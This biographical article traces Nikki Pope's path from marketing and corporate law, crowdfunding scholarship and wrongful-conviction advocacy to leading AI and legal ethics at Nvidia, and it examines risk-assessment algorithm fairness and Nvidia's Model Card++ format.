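# Nikki Pope: from law and wrongful-conviction work to AI ethics at Nvidia

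## What did Nikki Pope do in business and law before joining Nvidia?

Nikki Pope is an American lawyer who joined Nvidia in the summer of 2020 to lead its work on AI and legal ethics. Nvidia makes the graphics chips on which companies train and run many of the largest AI models. Pope had worked in advertising and marketing and then in corporate law, whereas people in AI ethics jobs often have a background in computer science, philosophy or public policy. Alongside her legal work, she spent years helping exonerees, who are people officially cleared of a conviction after new evidence of their innocence. She later studied risk-assessment algorithms, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court and which judges use in bail and sentencing decisions. Her study of these algorithms brought her to Nvidia's notice.

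Most of the public record of her earlier career consists of short biographies from employers and event organisers. Their outlines match, but some details differ, and few give years for particular jobs.

### From marketing to corporate law

Pope earned a BA in economics from Carleton College in Minnesota and an MBA from Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, where an alumni profile places her in the class of 1986 (Kellogg School of Management, 2024). She received a law degree (JD) from Santa Clara University in 2004. If she studied law for the usual three years, she had about fifteen years in business between finishing her MBA and starting law school.

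During that time, Pope worked in sales, marketing and advertising at the glassmaker Corning, the advertising agencies J. Walter Thompson and Ketchum, American Express and the cable company Comcast, according to Santa Clara Law (2018). The fullest biography, Santa Clara Law's *Nikki D. Pope*, leaves out Ketchum and adds Visto, a mobile email company. It describes the jobs only as "various management positions", so it is unclear how senior she was, and for how long. Pope told Kellogg in 2024 that two of her business school courses still shaped her work. She said an operations course had taught her to fit new tasks into existing processes, and a course on organisations had prepared her for meetings with engineers and scientists.

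She graduated from Santa Clara with honours and joined the Order of the Coif, an honour society for top law graduates. Her interest in technology law goes back at least to her time there, when she was senior comments editor of the school's *High Tech Law Journal*.

Nvidia's biographies add a fourth degree, an LLM (a master's in law), but differ on its subject. Nvidia's *Nikki Pope*, on the company's developer site, lists a "privacy LLM", while her author page on the Nvidia blog lists an LLM in intellectual property. It is unclear which is right. Santa Clara Law's biographies from her time on its staff, including the shorter one, Santa Clara Law's *Nikki Pope*, list no LLM, so she may have finished it after 2018. According to the blog page, she earned all four degrees at three schools. If that is right, the LLM came from Northwestern or Santa Clara, because Carleton has no law school. Santa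 Clara seems more likely, since she was working there.

Her first legal job was in the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department in Washington, which she joined through its Honors Program for new graduates. Life in Washington did not suit her, according to Santa Clara Law, and she returned to the San Francisco Bay Area to join Cooley, a law firm with a large technology practice.

Pope worked at Cooley twice. She first handled corporate transactions for young companies, especially venture financings, in which a start-up sells shares privately to professional investors. She left in 2010 to spend two years as a Teaching Scholar at Santa Clara Law. In 2012 she also served as interim head of the Northern California Innocence Project (NCIP), a university programme that works to free people wrongly convicted of crimes. When she returned to Cooley, her clients were almost all public companies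 and nonprofits. Public company work is different because these companies must make regular disclosures to anyone who might buy their stock, while a start-up negotiates with a few investors who can demand whatever information they want.

Nvidia says Pope spent ten years at Cooley, while Kellogg says she worked as an attorney for "nearly a decade" in total. In late 2018, Pope wrote that she had practiced in Silicon Valley for more than ten years. Any of these figures is possible because fourteen years passed between her graduation and her next job at Santa Clara, of which she spent two teaching and an unknown period in Washington.

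The job Pope left in 2020 was managing director of an institute at Santa Clara Law, so "law professor" is at best a loose description of it. CES, the consumer electronics trade show, introduced her in January 2024 as a former law professor, and Kellogg described her as leaving a "comfortable law professor position" for Nvidia. Nvidia and Black Hat's *Nikki Pope* (2024), a speaker page for a security conference, used the looser phrase "on the faculty". Santa Clara Law listed her as a Teaching Scholar for 2010–12 and as the institute's managing director from 2018. It also mentioned guest lectures at the university's business school.

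### The crowdfunding article

During her two years of teaching, Pope published "Crowdfunding Microstartups" in the University of Pennsylvania Journal of Business Law (2011), as sole author under the name Nikki D. Pope. In it, she urged the federal regulator to exempt small share offerings from its usual rules. Santa Clara Law credits her with three law review articles but gives no titles, and this is the only one that can be firmly matched to her.

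The article is about a crowdfunding problem that her start-up clients would have recognised. Crowdfunding means raising small sums from a large number of people, usually through a website. Securities law does not apply if contributors get a gift or an early copy of a product. But if they get shares, the company is selling securities and must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, under the Securities Act of 1933, unless an exemption applies.

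Registering securities costs far more than a very small company can hope to raise. According to *Making Equity Crowdfunding Work for the Unaccredited Crowd* (2014), companies pay an average of $2.5 million to register and another $1.5 million a year to stay compliant. Those companies are presumably much bigger than a two-person start-up, but the average registration cost is still more than eighty times the $28,583 that the median crowdfunding campaign raised in a study cited by C. Steven Bradford in *Crowdfunding and the Federal Securities Laws* (2012).

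The exemptions that existed in 2011 did not help much. Bradford, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, reviewed them and concluded that a crowdfunding site could use them only if it excluded most of the public and admitted either wealthy, sophisticated investors or people the entrepreneur already knew. Only 7.4% of American households met the net-worth test for "accredited" investors in 2010. To illustrate the conflict between crowdfunding and securities law, Bradford cited two advertising executives' campaign to buy the Pabst brewery. They collected about $200 million in pledges from more than five million people, about $40 each, before the SEC stopped them for failing to register.

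Pope's remedy was a new exemption with four conditions:

- The company could raise no more than $250,000 in any six months.
- No investor could put in more than $1,000.
- The company could not advertise or solicit the public.
- It would file a notice with the SEC, in whatever form the SEC chose.

Registration protects investors by requiring a company to disclose extensive information. Pope's scheme replaces much of that protection with the $1,000 limit, so an investor may know little about the company but cannot lose a ruinous amount on any one offering. A company that wanted the full $250,000 would need at least 250 investors. The limit does not make fraud less likely, however, and Bradford listed fraud among the risks of such investments, along with business failure, self-dealing by founders and difficulty reselling the shares. His own plan kept the antifraud rules and left investors to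 bear the other risks, with a similar cap on how much they could invest.

The third condition is hard to meet because crowdfunding relies on strangers finding the offer, and a share offer on an open website looks very much like public solicitation. Bradford's design was the more workable of the two on this point because it regulated the websites. His exemption would cover only offerings on sites that were open to the public, gave no investment advice and made investors complete a simple education requirement.

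Soon afterwards, Congress passed the Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act, or JOBS Act, which President Obama signed in April 2012. Its third title created a crowdfunding exemption. The proposals of the time compare with that exemption as follows.

| Proposal or law | Most a company could raise | Most one person could invest | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Economies Law Center petition, July 2010 | $100,000 | $100 | The two caps |
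| Pope, 2011 | $250,000 in six months | $1,000 | Notice to the SEC, no advertising |
| Bradford, 2012 | $250,000–500,000 a year | $500 or 2% of income, whichever is greater | Sale through an open website that meets set standards |
| JOBS Act, 2012 | $1 million a year | $2,000, or 5% to 10% of income, by tier | Sale through a registered intermediary, with disclosures |

The Act allowed larger amounts than Pope's formula, which works out at $500,000 a year, but it required much more procedure. As Business Law Today's *Cents and Sensibility* explains, a company must sell online through a single registered broker-dealer or funding portal. It must also prepare financial statements and disclosure documents. Raising $100,000 under the SEC's draft rules would cost about $39,000, according to an estimate from early 2014. The SEC did not adopt final rules until October 2015, and companies could not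 use them until May 2016.

Later proposals and cost estimates support Pope's preference for a simple filing. Jo Won, a business lawyer writing in the *Lewis & Clark Law Review*, argued that the SEC should raise the limit and add a de minimis exception for offerings too small to justify the paperwork. The SEC raised the limit to $5 million in November 2020, but the paperwork still burdens the smallest offerings most. Regulation A, an older exemption, is no cheaper. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites the SEC's own estimate that the form for Regulation A's lower tier takes 748 hours and $74,800 in outside legal fees. Those fees alone would take 30% of the money raised in a $250,000 offering. The Cato Institute wants a "micro-offering" exemption with a dollar threshold and no complex filings, which is close to what Pope proposed fifteen years earlier.

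None of this shows that she influenced the law. The $1 million ceiling came from a lobbying group, Startup Exemption, which had proposed it to the SEC in December 2010, months before her article appeared. Bradford's survey of reform proposals has separate sections on that group, the Sustainable Economies Law Center and the White House, but none on Pope. The article is better evidence of how she approached a regulatory problem. She accepted that the public needed protection and looked for the lightest rule that would provide it.

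### Running the High Tech Law Institute

Santa Clara Law announced on 28 June 2018 that Pope would succeed Tom Lavelle, who was retiring, as managing director of its High Tech Law Institute. The institute, founded in 1998, coordinates the school's work in intellectual property, biotechnology and privacy. It is now called the Datta Center for High Tech Law. Santa Clara Law (2025) was still using the old name for events in October 2025, which suggests that the name changed later, but the school's announcements give neither a date nor a reason.

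The job drew on her experience in both business and law. Lisa Kloppenberg, then dean of the law school, said she expected Pope to engage with Silicon Valley law firms and corporations, and praised her "keen marketing focus" and knowledge of the law. HTLI ran certificate programmes for students and an annual In-House Counsel Institute for company lawyers. Over five years, 152 students had advised 130 start-ups through its Entrepreneurs' Law Clinic. Law firms and companies supported the institute as paying "benefactors". Faculty were at least partly responsible for academic direction, with the law professor Eric Goldman serving as co-director in 2019.

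Pope set out her plans in her first Santa Clara Law newsletter, sent in late 2018, when she was in her fifth month in the job. She wanted a new website, a podcast, skills workshops for patent and copyright litigators, and a morning lecture series for practising lawyers called Breakfast Bytes. The series began that November with Andrei Iancu, then director of the US Patent and Trademark Office. She also described meeting a man at a graduation event at San Quentin prison who was about to join a company that built digital doubles of people, copying their personality and speech. Pope found the idea "more than a little creepy". She wondered whether a double with its own experiences might eventually become an individual, and whether it would have rights.

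The same newsletter reported on the Second Chances & Empathy Hackathon, which was organised by the law professor Colleen Chien and her colleague Laura Norris, not by Pope. HTLI was one of six sponsors. On a Saturday in October 2018, more than 90 students and alumni from law, engineering and social justice programmes looked for ways to help people with criminal records who don't know they qualify for relief, such as expungement. Chien, whose research inspired the event, estimated that 25 to 30 million Americans had records they could already legally clear. Pope also did not create the school's course on AI, its student AI club or Chien's lecture series on AI and social problems.

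Santa Clara Law (2019) describes some of her own team's work. In January 2019 HTLI brought together a prosecutor, a public defender and a genealogist who had helped to identify the Golden State Killer to discuss the use of family DNA data in cold cases, and more than 80 people came. The spring programme also covered Chinese intellectual property law, compared European and Californian privacy rules, and included the fourth In-House Counsel Institute, which had more than 30 speakers over two and a half days. That year 73 students were candidates for the High Tech Law Certificate and five for the privacy law certificate.

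One HTLI project came close to the subject that would later lead Pope to Nvidia. For the games evening at a March workshop of internet law scholars, HTLI commissioned HAL of Justice, a role-playing game in which AI has taken over the courts. Players argued cases, such as whether a human should be allowed to drive a car on a special occasion, and the onlookers jointly played the AI and decided them. HTLI also planned a symposium on criminal justice and technology for that October, and while at the institute Pope did her own research on the algorithms that real courts use.

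## What has she done for people wrongly convicted of crimes?

Pope has helped exonerees as a manager, author and fundraiser, not as their lawyer. In *Author features the exonerated* (2016), an article in the Mississippi newspaper The Daily Leader, she said her background as an attorney was not in criminal defence. She says she joined NCIP's advisory board in about 2005, soon after law school. In 2018, Santa Clara Law said only that she had been on the board for "many years".

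NCIP began in 2001, when California was about to let prisoners seek DNA testing after conviction. Its legal director, Linda Starr, told the radio station KALW in *How wrongful convictions happen* that the project helped draft that legislation. Kathleen "Cookie" Ridolfi was the founding executive director. Pope became interim executive director in 2012, and Santa Clara University announced a permanent director, David Onek, in May 2013 (*David Onek Named Executive Director of Northern California Innocence Project*, 2013), so her term can have lasted sixteen months at most. NCIP has its own lawyers for the casework. One of them, supervising attorney Paige Kaneb, described the job as fitting together physical evidence, expert opinions and witness statements while trying not to settle on any theory too early, "including innocence".

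### From prison cookbook to exonerees' stories

In 2012 Pope also asked her longtime friend Courtney B. Lance, an internal auditor in Chicago, to write a book with her, according to The Chicago Reporter. They planned a cookbook of prison food, but once they began interviewing people, they decided the stories mattered more than the recipes. Post Hill published *Pruno, Ramen, and a Side of Hope: Stories of Surviving Wrongful Conviction* in 2015.

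The title dates from when the book was planned as a cookbook. Pruno is alcohol that prisoners brew themselves (Ang, 2019, *Stories of Surviving Wrongful Conviction*), and ramen is the instant noodles that much prison cooking depends on. The finished book still includes a few recipes, alongside poems. The hope in the title is also connected to food, as Maurice Caldwell, one of the exonerees in the book, told an audience in 2019 that food always gave prisoners hope.

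The book covers ten exonerees and their families. For each exoneree, it describes the case, the exoneree's experience and the experience of someone close to them. Ridolfi wrote the foreword and Kaneb an introductory chapter. Both had worked on such cases and supplied some of the legal expertise that Pope and Lance lacked. Pope told Santa Clara Magazine (2018) that half of the proceeds would go to the exonerees, and that she and Lance had promised part of their own half to organisations that help the wrongly convicted.

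An audiobook followed, narrated by Whoopi Goldberg and the broadcaster Bill Kurtis, with a cast that included Ashley Judd and Esai Morales. The Pruno Fund (2022), the nonprofit that Pope and Lance later founded, calls the audiobook "award-winning" but does not name the award. In the same announcement, the fund promised a second edition later that year, with cover art by the exoneree Fernando Bermudez.

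Bernstein (2016), an early reader, admired the people in *Pruno, Ramen, and a Side of Hope* but thought the book's one flaw was that it lacked a call to action. He asked where readers should begin if the treatment of exonerees is unjust.

### Sabrina Butler's story

Sabrina Butler tells her own story in the chapter "Death Row Be Gone". Her son Walter died in Mississippi on 11 April 1989, aged about nine months. Police arrested her the next day, and the state charged her with capital murder. She had two court-appointed lawyers. One spoke to her briefly and left, and she did not meet the full defence team until two days before the trial. She recalls that one of them was drunk throughout and sucked peppermints to hide the smell. They told her not to testify because they had the case "nipped in the bud".

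The jury convicted her. On 14 March 1990, aged eighteen, she was sentenced to death, with her execution set for 2 July. She spent twenty-three hours a day in a six-by-nine-foot cell behind a line of red tape on the floor. Nobody had told her that the state could not execute her until she had exhausted her state appeals, so when 2 July came she paced the cell and thought every sound of footsteps or keys was the guards coming to kill her. Susan Balfour, the only other woman on death row there, explained the rule to her through a vent between their cells.

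Butler kept crying and not eating until a guard warned her that she might face a psychiatric evaluation and medication. She had a pencil and paper, and started writing about the inmates she could see from her window. Later the two women could take their daily hour in the yard together, after signing papers saying they would not hurt each other.

She spent two years and nine months on death row, until about the end of 1992, and more than six years in prison altogether, so she was released in 1995 or later. Medical evidence eventually showed that Walter had died of an illness. The Pruno Fund describes her as the first woman exonerated from death row.

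Her chapter is strong evidence of how the trial and the prison felt to her, but weaker evidence of what the lawyers knew or why the jury believed the prosecution. Judging those questions would require the court record.

### The Pruno Fund

After release, exonerees are not entitled to the support services available to parolees, and most receive no compensation. Pope says this surprises most people. Bernstein explains that the services exclude exonerees because parole programmes exist to prevent repeat offences, and exonerees did not commit the original offence. Pope argued in 2019 that innocence projects cannot fill the gap because they are not equipped to provide social services.

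She and Lance set up the Pruno Fund in 2017 to help exonerees. Its first tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists Pope as president and shows no income. The fund makes emergency grants for housing, utility bills, doctors' visits and essential transport. It also trains and certifies exonerees as public speakers, according to Benevity's charity profile, *The Pruno Fund*.

The fund is small, and most of its spending does not go on grants. Siviq's *The Pruno Fund Inc*, a compilation of its tax data, shows that revenue rose from $54,616 in 2019 to a peak of $118,049 in 2020, and stood at $87,031 in 2024. The fund's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* breaks down that year's spending of $126,264:

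| 2024 spending | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $60,419 | 48% |
| Other expenses, including a communications workshop and advertising | $32,742 | 26% |
| Grants | $27,716 | 22% |
| Contractors and professional fees | $5,387 | 4% |

None of the salary money went to Pope or Lance, who each volunteered about nine hours a week. The fund spent $39,233 more than it raised and ended the year with $120,550, slightly less than it would need to cover another year of spending at the same rate.

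The filing also lists $27,796 in grants awarded "to date" to 38 people, an average of about $730 each. That total is almost identical to the figure for 2024 alone, so it is unclear whether it covers one year or the fund's whole history. If it is the lifetime total, grants were only about 8% of the fund's spending from 2019 to 2024. Judging the fund by grants alone would be a little unfair, because the speaker programme is also meant to pay exonerees, but the filing does not show how much they earned from it.

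That programme, the Pruno Fund Speakers Bureau, draws on Pope's years in marketing. She said in 2022 that it was meant to get exonerees paid for telling their stories and to offer them as speakers to organisations that wanted to "engage and motivate" employees and members. The fund promoted it with five monthly online conversations from June to October 2022, hosted by the Chicago public radio journalist Natalie Y. Moore. Tickets cost $15 an episode or $50 for the series. Butler was the only speaker in the first episode. The fund advertised ten exonerees, but one of the ten speakers was the mother of an exoneree, Arthur Carmona.

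### Why innocent people stay in prison

In December 2019, Magdaleno interviewed Pope and two other speakers from a panel at Santa Clara University's library for *Perspectives on Exoneration*. At trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but after conviction, Pope said, the prisoner has to prove innocence, usually with a volunteer lawyer and often without access to the evidence, which prosecutors typically refuse to hand over. Exonerating one person can cost millions of dollars.

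She was right that the burden moves to the prisoner, but a prisoner can also win by proving that the trial was unfair, as Caldwell did. San Francisco police arrested him in 1990, at age 22, for the murder of Judy Acosta, and a jury convicted him in 1991 on the testimony of a single eyewitness. NCIP later found a statement from another man saying that he was the killer, according to Santa Clara Law. But Judge Charles Haines overturned the conviction in December 2010 on the ground that Caldwell's trial lawyer had been ineffective, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors declined to try him again, and he left jail in March 2011.

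The distinction affected Caldwell's claim for state compensation. Pope said in 2019 that a court had declared him "factually innocent" and that he was still waiting for compensation because law enforcement kept opposing it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported instead that the state denied him compensation because he had never managed to prove factual innocence. He therefore faced the burden Pope described even after his release, since he had to prove that he had not committed the crime in order to be paid. The City Attorney also continued to call him a murderer.

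Caldwell eventually got money from the city. In 2012 he sued San Francisco and three police officers, alleging that they fabricated evidence by persuading the witness to identify him. The city's Board of Supervisors gave final approval to an $8 million settlement in October 2021 (Mission Local, 2021), about $400,000 for each year he spent in prison. Daily Journal's *San Francisco agrees to pay $8M after vacated murder conviction* (2021) reports that the city said it was settling because a decades-old case would be difficult to retry, not because anyone had proved misconduct or innocence. Pope was therefore wrong about the legal detail but right about the delay, since the money came more than ten years after his release and nearly two years after her interview.

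### Is mistaken identification the main cause?

Pope called mistaken identification "the number 1 cause of wrongful conviction" and wanted police to change how they run eyewitness identifications. *Why Do Wrongful Convictions Happen?*, from the University of Colorado Boulder, explains that a witness can make a mistake if, for example, the suspect is the only person in a line-up who closely matches the description. Pope praised New Jersey, whose attorney general had adopted best practices, and criticised California police departments that refused to do so, mostly because of the cost. The Northern California Innocence Project reviewed California police policies in *Blind Acceptance*.

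The National Registry of Exonerations, a database of American cases since 1989, does not support that ranking. The 2024 figures below come from its *2024 Annual Report*, except the one for official misconduct, which comes from a summary by MSUToday (2025). They add up to far more than 100% because most cases have several contributing factors.

| Contributing factor | Share of 2024 exonerations |
|---|---|
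| Perjury or false accusation | 72% |
| Official misconduct | 71% |
| Inadequate legal defence | 33% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 29% |
| Mistaken witness identification | 26% |
| False confession | 15% |

Mistaken identification ranks fifth. Its share of all exonerations in the database is similar, at 28%. The order had not changed since Pope spoke, because the Registry's first report, in 2012, already put perjury and false accusation ahead of mistaken identification, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What causes wrongful convictions*.

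Her claim does hold for people cleared by DNA testing, among whom mistaken identification is the leading factor. The two lists differ because they contain different mixes of crimes. NCIP grew out of DNA testing, which may be why Pope used that ranking. Her case for better procedures hardly depends on it. Mistaken identification is a factor in more than a quarter of known exonerations, so it is worth fixing, and changing how police run a line-up is surely easier than stopping witnesses from lying.

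Pope cited more than 2,500 exonerations since 1989, with an average of 155 a year over the previous five years, but the total has since grown. The Registry had recorded 3,646 by the end of 2024, according to The Charles Smith Blog (2025), which follows wrongful convictions. Another 97 in 2025, well below the average she cited, bring the total to at least 3,743. The share involving bad forensic evidence rose to 40% in 2025, according to The Charles Smith Blog (2026).

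### Prosecutors and Connick v. Thompson

Pope had some hope for conviction integrity units, teams inside a district attorney's office that re-examine its past convictions. Santa Clara County had one, and so did Dallas, which she considered an unlikely place for it. But a unit is only as good as the district attorney in charge, she said, and Dallas voters had removed the district attorney who had created theirs.

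Of the 97 exonerations the Registry counted for 2025, 70 involved official misconduct, and in 55 of those cases, officials had failed to disclose evidence that helped the defence, according to Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*. A conviction integrity unit may therefore have to investigate its own colleagues, which is a further reason for caution, but it can also look in files that the defence has never seen.

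The U.S. Supreme Court case that angered Pope most, *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), also concerned hidden evidence. In 1985 New Orleans prosecutors charged John Thompson with murder. Publicity about the charge led the victims of an unrelated robbery to identify him as their attacker. A laboratory found that blood the robber had left on one victim's clothing was type B. Prosecutors never gave the laboratory's report to the defence, and a jury convicted Thompson of attempted armed robbery. Because of that conviction, he chose not to testify at his murder trial, where he was sentenced to death.

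In 1999, a month before Thompson's scheduled execution, his investigator found the report. Thompson's blood was type O. The courts threw out both convictions, and a new jury acquitted him of the murder in 2003. He had spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row. He sued the district attorney's office, and a jury awarded him $14 million. An evenly divided appeals court let the award stand.

The Supreme Court overturned Thompson's award by five votes to four. Pope said that the ruling "amounts to absolute immunity to prosecutors", but its holding was narrower. The prosecutors' office had conceded that withholding the report violated *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 decision that requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused. The Court had to decide whether the office itself was liable for failing to train its staff. Under federal civil rights law, a local government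 is not liable merely because it employs someone who breaks the law. Thompson had to show that the office was deliberately indifferent to an obvious need for training, and the majority held that a single *Brady* violation could not show this.

Ordinarily a plaintiff needs to show a pattern of similar violations. Louisiana courts had overturned four convictions in the preceding ten years because of *Brady* violations by the same office. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, did not count them because none involved blood evidence, a laboratory report or any other physical or scientific evidence. He also reasoned that prosecutors, unlike newly armed police officers, start the job with legal training and a professional duty to look up what they do not know. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in a dissent for four justices, argued that the office's many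 failures made this one of the rare cases in which a pattern was unnecessary.

Pope's reading therefore overstates the law. The decision concerned an office's liability, created no new immunity for individual prosecutors, and left open a suit by someone who could prove a pattern of violations. But her reading describes Thompson's own position much more accurately. Separate doctrine already protects individual prosecutors from damages claims over how they conduct a trial, so the office was his realistic target. And if four earlier violations are too dissimilar to count as a pattern, few exonerees will be able to prove one, especially when the violation consists of hiding evidence.

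## How did she come to Nvidia, and what does her job there involve?

In *AI Mythbusting*, a Tech'ed Up podcast interview recorded about two years after ChatGPT appeared, Pope traced her interest in algorithms to her time on the advisory board of the Northern California Innocence Project. Serving there, she said, led her to look at how courts and police use technology. When she took over the High Tech Law Institute in 2018, she chose to research predictive algorithms in criminal justice, including the ones judges consult on bail and sentencing.

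### Research on bail and sentencing algorithms

According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, risk-assessment algorithms use facts such as employment, family background and neighbourhood crime to produce either a percentage or a rating from low to high. Many are proprietary, so a defendant may be unable to find out how the software calculated a score.

Supporters hoped software would be less biased than judges. Ngozi Okidegbe, a law professor interviewed for Boston University's *Algorithms Were Supposed to Reduce Bias in Criminal Justice*, agrees that a less biased algorithm should in theory mean fewer Black and Indigenous people in jail, but warns that algorithms can discriminate too. Pope reached a similar view, calling her research "very eye-opening" about AI's problems, especially for women and minorities.

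She also mentioned writing papers at the time, but no published paper from the project is known, so it is unclear which algorithms she studied, what data she had or what she concluded about any particular tool. She may not have finished, since she was also running the institute and left after two years.

An example shows why the subject is difficult. Suppose a court uses the same tool on two groups of 100 defendants. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags as high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those it does not flag. So a flag means the same thing in both groups, but the tool flags 50 people in group A and 25 in group B.

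| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffend | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 20 | 10 |
| Not flagged, reoffend | 10 | 15 |
| Not flagged, do not reoffend | 40 | 60 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

People in group A who would never have reoffended are more than twice as likely as those in group B to be labelled high-risk, and they may wait for trial in jail because of it. The tool also misses half of the reoffenders in group B but only a quarter of those in group A, so both kinds of error favour group B.

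The difference arises because 40% of group A reoffend, against 30% of group B. If *r* is a group's reoffending rate, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *c* the share of reoffenders the tool catches, then:

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

If *r* differs between the groups and *v* is the same, the wrongly flagged shares can match only if the tool catches a smaller share of reoffenders in the group with the higher rate. Unless the tool is perfect, someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

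This was the central issue in a well-known 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment algorithm. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, examined its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores were fair because a high score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races. Both sides could be right about the numbers, as in the invented example. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula above in 2017.

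A fair score would not determine what happens in court, because judges can ignore it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia often departed from the algorithm's recommendation when sentencing, particularly to show leniency to young defendants.

### The call from Nvidia

Pope was still doing this research when a former partner at her old law firm, who had moved to Nvidia, called to offer her a job. She did not name him or the firm, but Cooley is the only law firm in her biographies. Nvidia had just created the post, Head of AI and Legal Ethics, and she said she "didn't know what that was". But she had been trying to get into Nvidia for years, and she knew and cared about the subject. She joined in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made AI ethics a common corporate concern.

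Her title varies from source to source. Deloitte's podcast *Solving for Tech Ethics* introduced her as "AI and legal ethics leader" in an episode that Podchaser's *Multi-lens technology ethics with NVIDIA's Nikki Pope* (2021) dates to 8 November 2021. At CES in January 2024 she was "global lead for AI & Legal Ethics". Futurum Group's *AI in Context* (2024) lists her as Senior Director, AI and Legal Ethics, on a panel at Nvidia's own conference that March. In August 2024 Black Hat described her as in-house counsel and leader of the Trustworthy AI initiative. These titles seem to describe one job, with "senior director" as her rank, rather than a series of promotions.

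Pope is probably still Nvidia's Head of AI & Legal Ethics, though there is no dated confirmation from 2026. Nvidia named her as an author of a risk document that applied from August 2025, and its undated biographies still describe her in the role. In its sustainability report for the year to 25 January 2026, the company says its Head of AI & Legal Ethics leads its Trustworthy AI work, but it does not name the person.

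### Lawyer and internal adviser

Pope told Tech'ed Up that she thinks about which vendors Nvidia works with, which models it releases, how it trains them and on what data, and which uses it will support. Nvidia calls her an "internal advisor to development teams building AI systems" and says her volunteer work with exonerees informs the ethics part of the job. She is also in-house counsel, so her client is Nvidia rather than the people its models affect.

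Dedicated product and risk teams support her and work with engineers and security staff across the company, according to Nvidia. An internal AI Ethics Committee, with members from engineering, business, research, public policy and legal, advises on generative AI. Before releasing a model, a team must meet set requirements and get approval for its datasets. A dashboard tracks how many of the essential steps the team has completed, and software built with an outside law firm identifies the legal obligations that apply to each model.

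It is unclear how much power Pope has, because Nvidia does not disclose whether she sits on the committee, whether she can block a release or how often anyone has blocked one. The word "adviser" may understate her influence, since product teams tend to listen to a company lawyer, but that doesn't mean she has a veto.

### Four principles, and a dispute over data

Pope set out the principles she asks teams to follow in Nvidia's *What Is Trustworthy AI?*, an article for the company blog shortly before its March 2024 conference:

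- **Privacy.** Developers should follow the law and protect personal data. Hospitals, for example, can train a model jointly without any patient records leaving their own servers, a method called federated learning.
- **Safety and security.** A system should work as intended and resist misuse. Developers can add guardrails, which are limits on a chatbot's topics, language and connections to other software.
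- **Transparency.** Users and others affected should be able to find out how a model was trained and how it works.
- **Nondiscrimination.** Developers should look for signs that a model treats groups unfairly, and correct gaps in its training data.

The article is also marketing, since it recommends Nvidia products under every heading. Its principles are too general to settle hard cases. On *Trustworthy AI*, the programme's main web page, Nvidia promises to "minimize bias", but the court example above shows that reducing one kind of unfairness can increase another. Nvidia also asks developers there to explain in plain language how a system arrived at its output, which is a hard standard to meet for large language models. Pope was more careful in her article, where she acknowledged that no single method of explanation suits every model and audience.

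She wrote that developers should ask whether data is "socially responsible to use" as well as whether the law allows it. She also wrote that they should check whether people gave appropriate consent if a model relies on their images, voices, artistic work or health records.

Five months later, in August 2024, the technology news site 404 Media reported, based on leaked messages and documents, that Nvidia had downloaded huge numbers of videos from YouTube and other sources to train AI models. Employees who raised legal concerns were told that the project had clearance from the top of the company. Nvidia said it complied fully with the letter and spirit of copyright law. David Millette, a YouTube creator, filed a proposed class action against the company that month.

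There is no evidence that Pope approved the downloads or took part in them. But Nvidia defended them as legal, while her article had asked developers to go beyond what was legal and consider consent. Nvidia has met that standard in at least one other project. According to *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), it worked with the photo agency Getty Images on datasets with "strict and comprehensive consent" for copyrighted material. Seeking consent for millions of online videos would be much harder, which is presumably why companies prefer to argue that they do not need it.

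### Model Card++

The programme's most visible product is Model Card++, Nvidia's extended model card. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and other researchers proposed the original model card in 2019, a short document describing what a model is for, how well it works for different groups and where it fails. According to Nvidia's *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, the company developed its own version in 2020, the year Pope arrived.

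Pope co-wrote that post. Nvidia describes the format as a joint effort by its engineering, product, research, security and legal teams, with help from a consultant on algorithmic bias, and does not credit any one person with inventing it. Her co-authors include Michael Boone, who manages Trustworthy AI products, Dina Yared, who manages the company's AI transparency documents, and Chaowei Xiao, a research scientist.

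Each card has six parts:

1. The **overview** covers the usual ground, including the model's purpose, training data, performance and licence.
2. The **++ Promise** is a checklist of steps Nvidia takes to make its models trustworthy. It appears on every card, so it reveals nothing about a particular model.
3. The **bias** subcard describes what the developers did to reduce unwanted bias.
4. The **explainability** subcard covers the model's intended users, example fields of use and decision logic.
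5. The **privacy** subcard discloses any use of personal data.
6. The **safety and security** subcard deals with risks and possible effects on safety.

Nvidia surveyed developers while designing the format. Of those who responded, 90% agreed that model cards were important and 70% would recommend existing cards as they were, though Nvidia does not report how many people it asked. They cared most about performance and licensing, then ethical considerations. They also wanted more detail on training data, especially any bias in it, and on safety and security. The subcards address those requests, but the ranking suggests that many developers read a card mainly to find out whether a model works and whether they may use it.

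A reader can still learn very little from a completed card. The privacy subcard for one Nvidia model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, consists largely of yes-or-no answers. According to the subcard, every training dataset has a known origin and Nvidia did not train the model on users' prompts. The answer to whether Nvidia has the disclosures made to people whose personal data it collected is "N/A", but the answer to the next question, whether it kept that data to the minimum required, is "Yes". These answers conflict, because the first should be "N/A" only if there was no personal data, and in that case the second should be "N/A" too.

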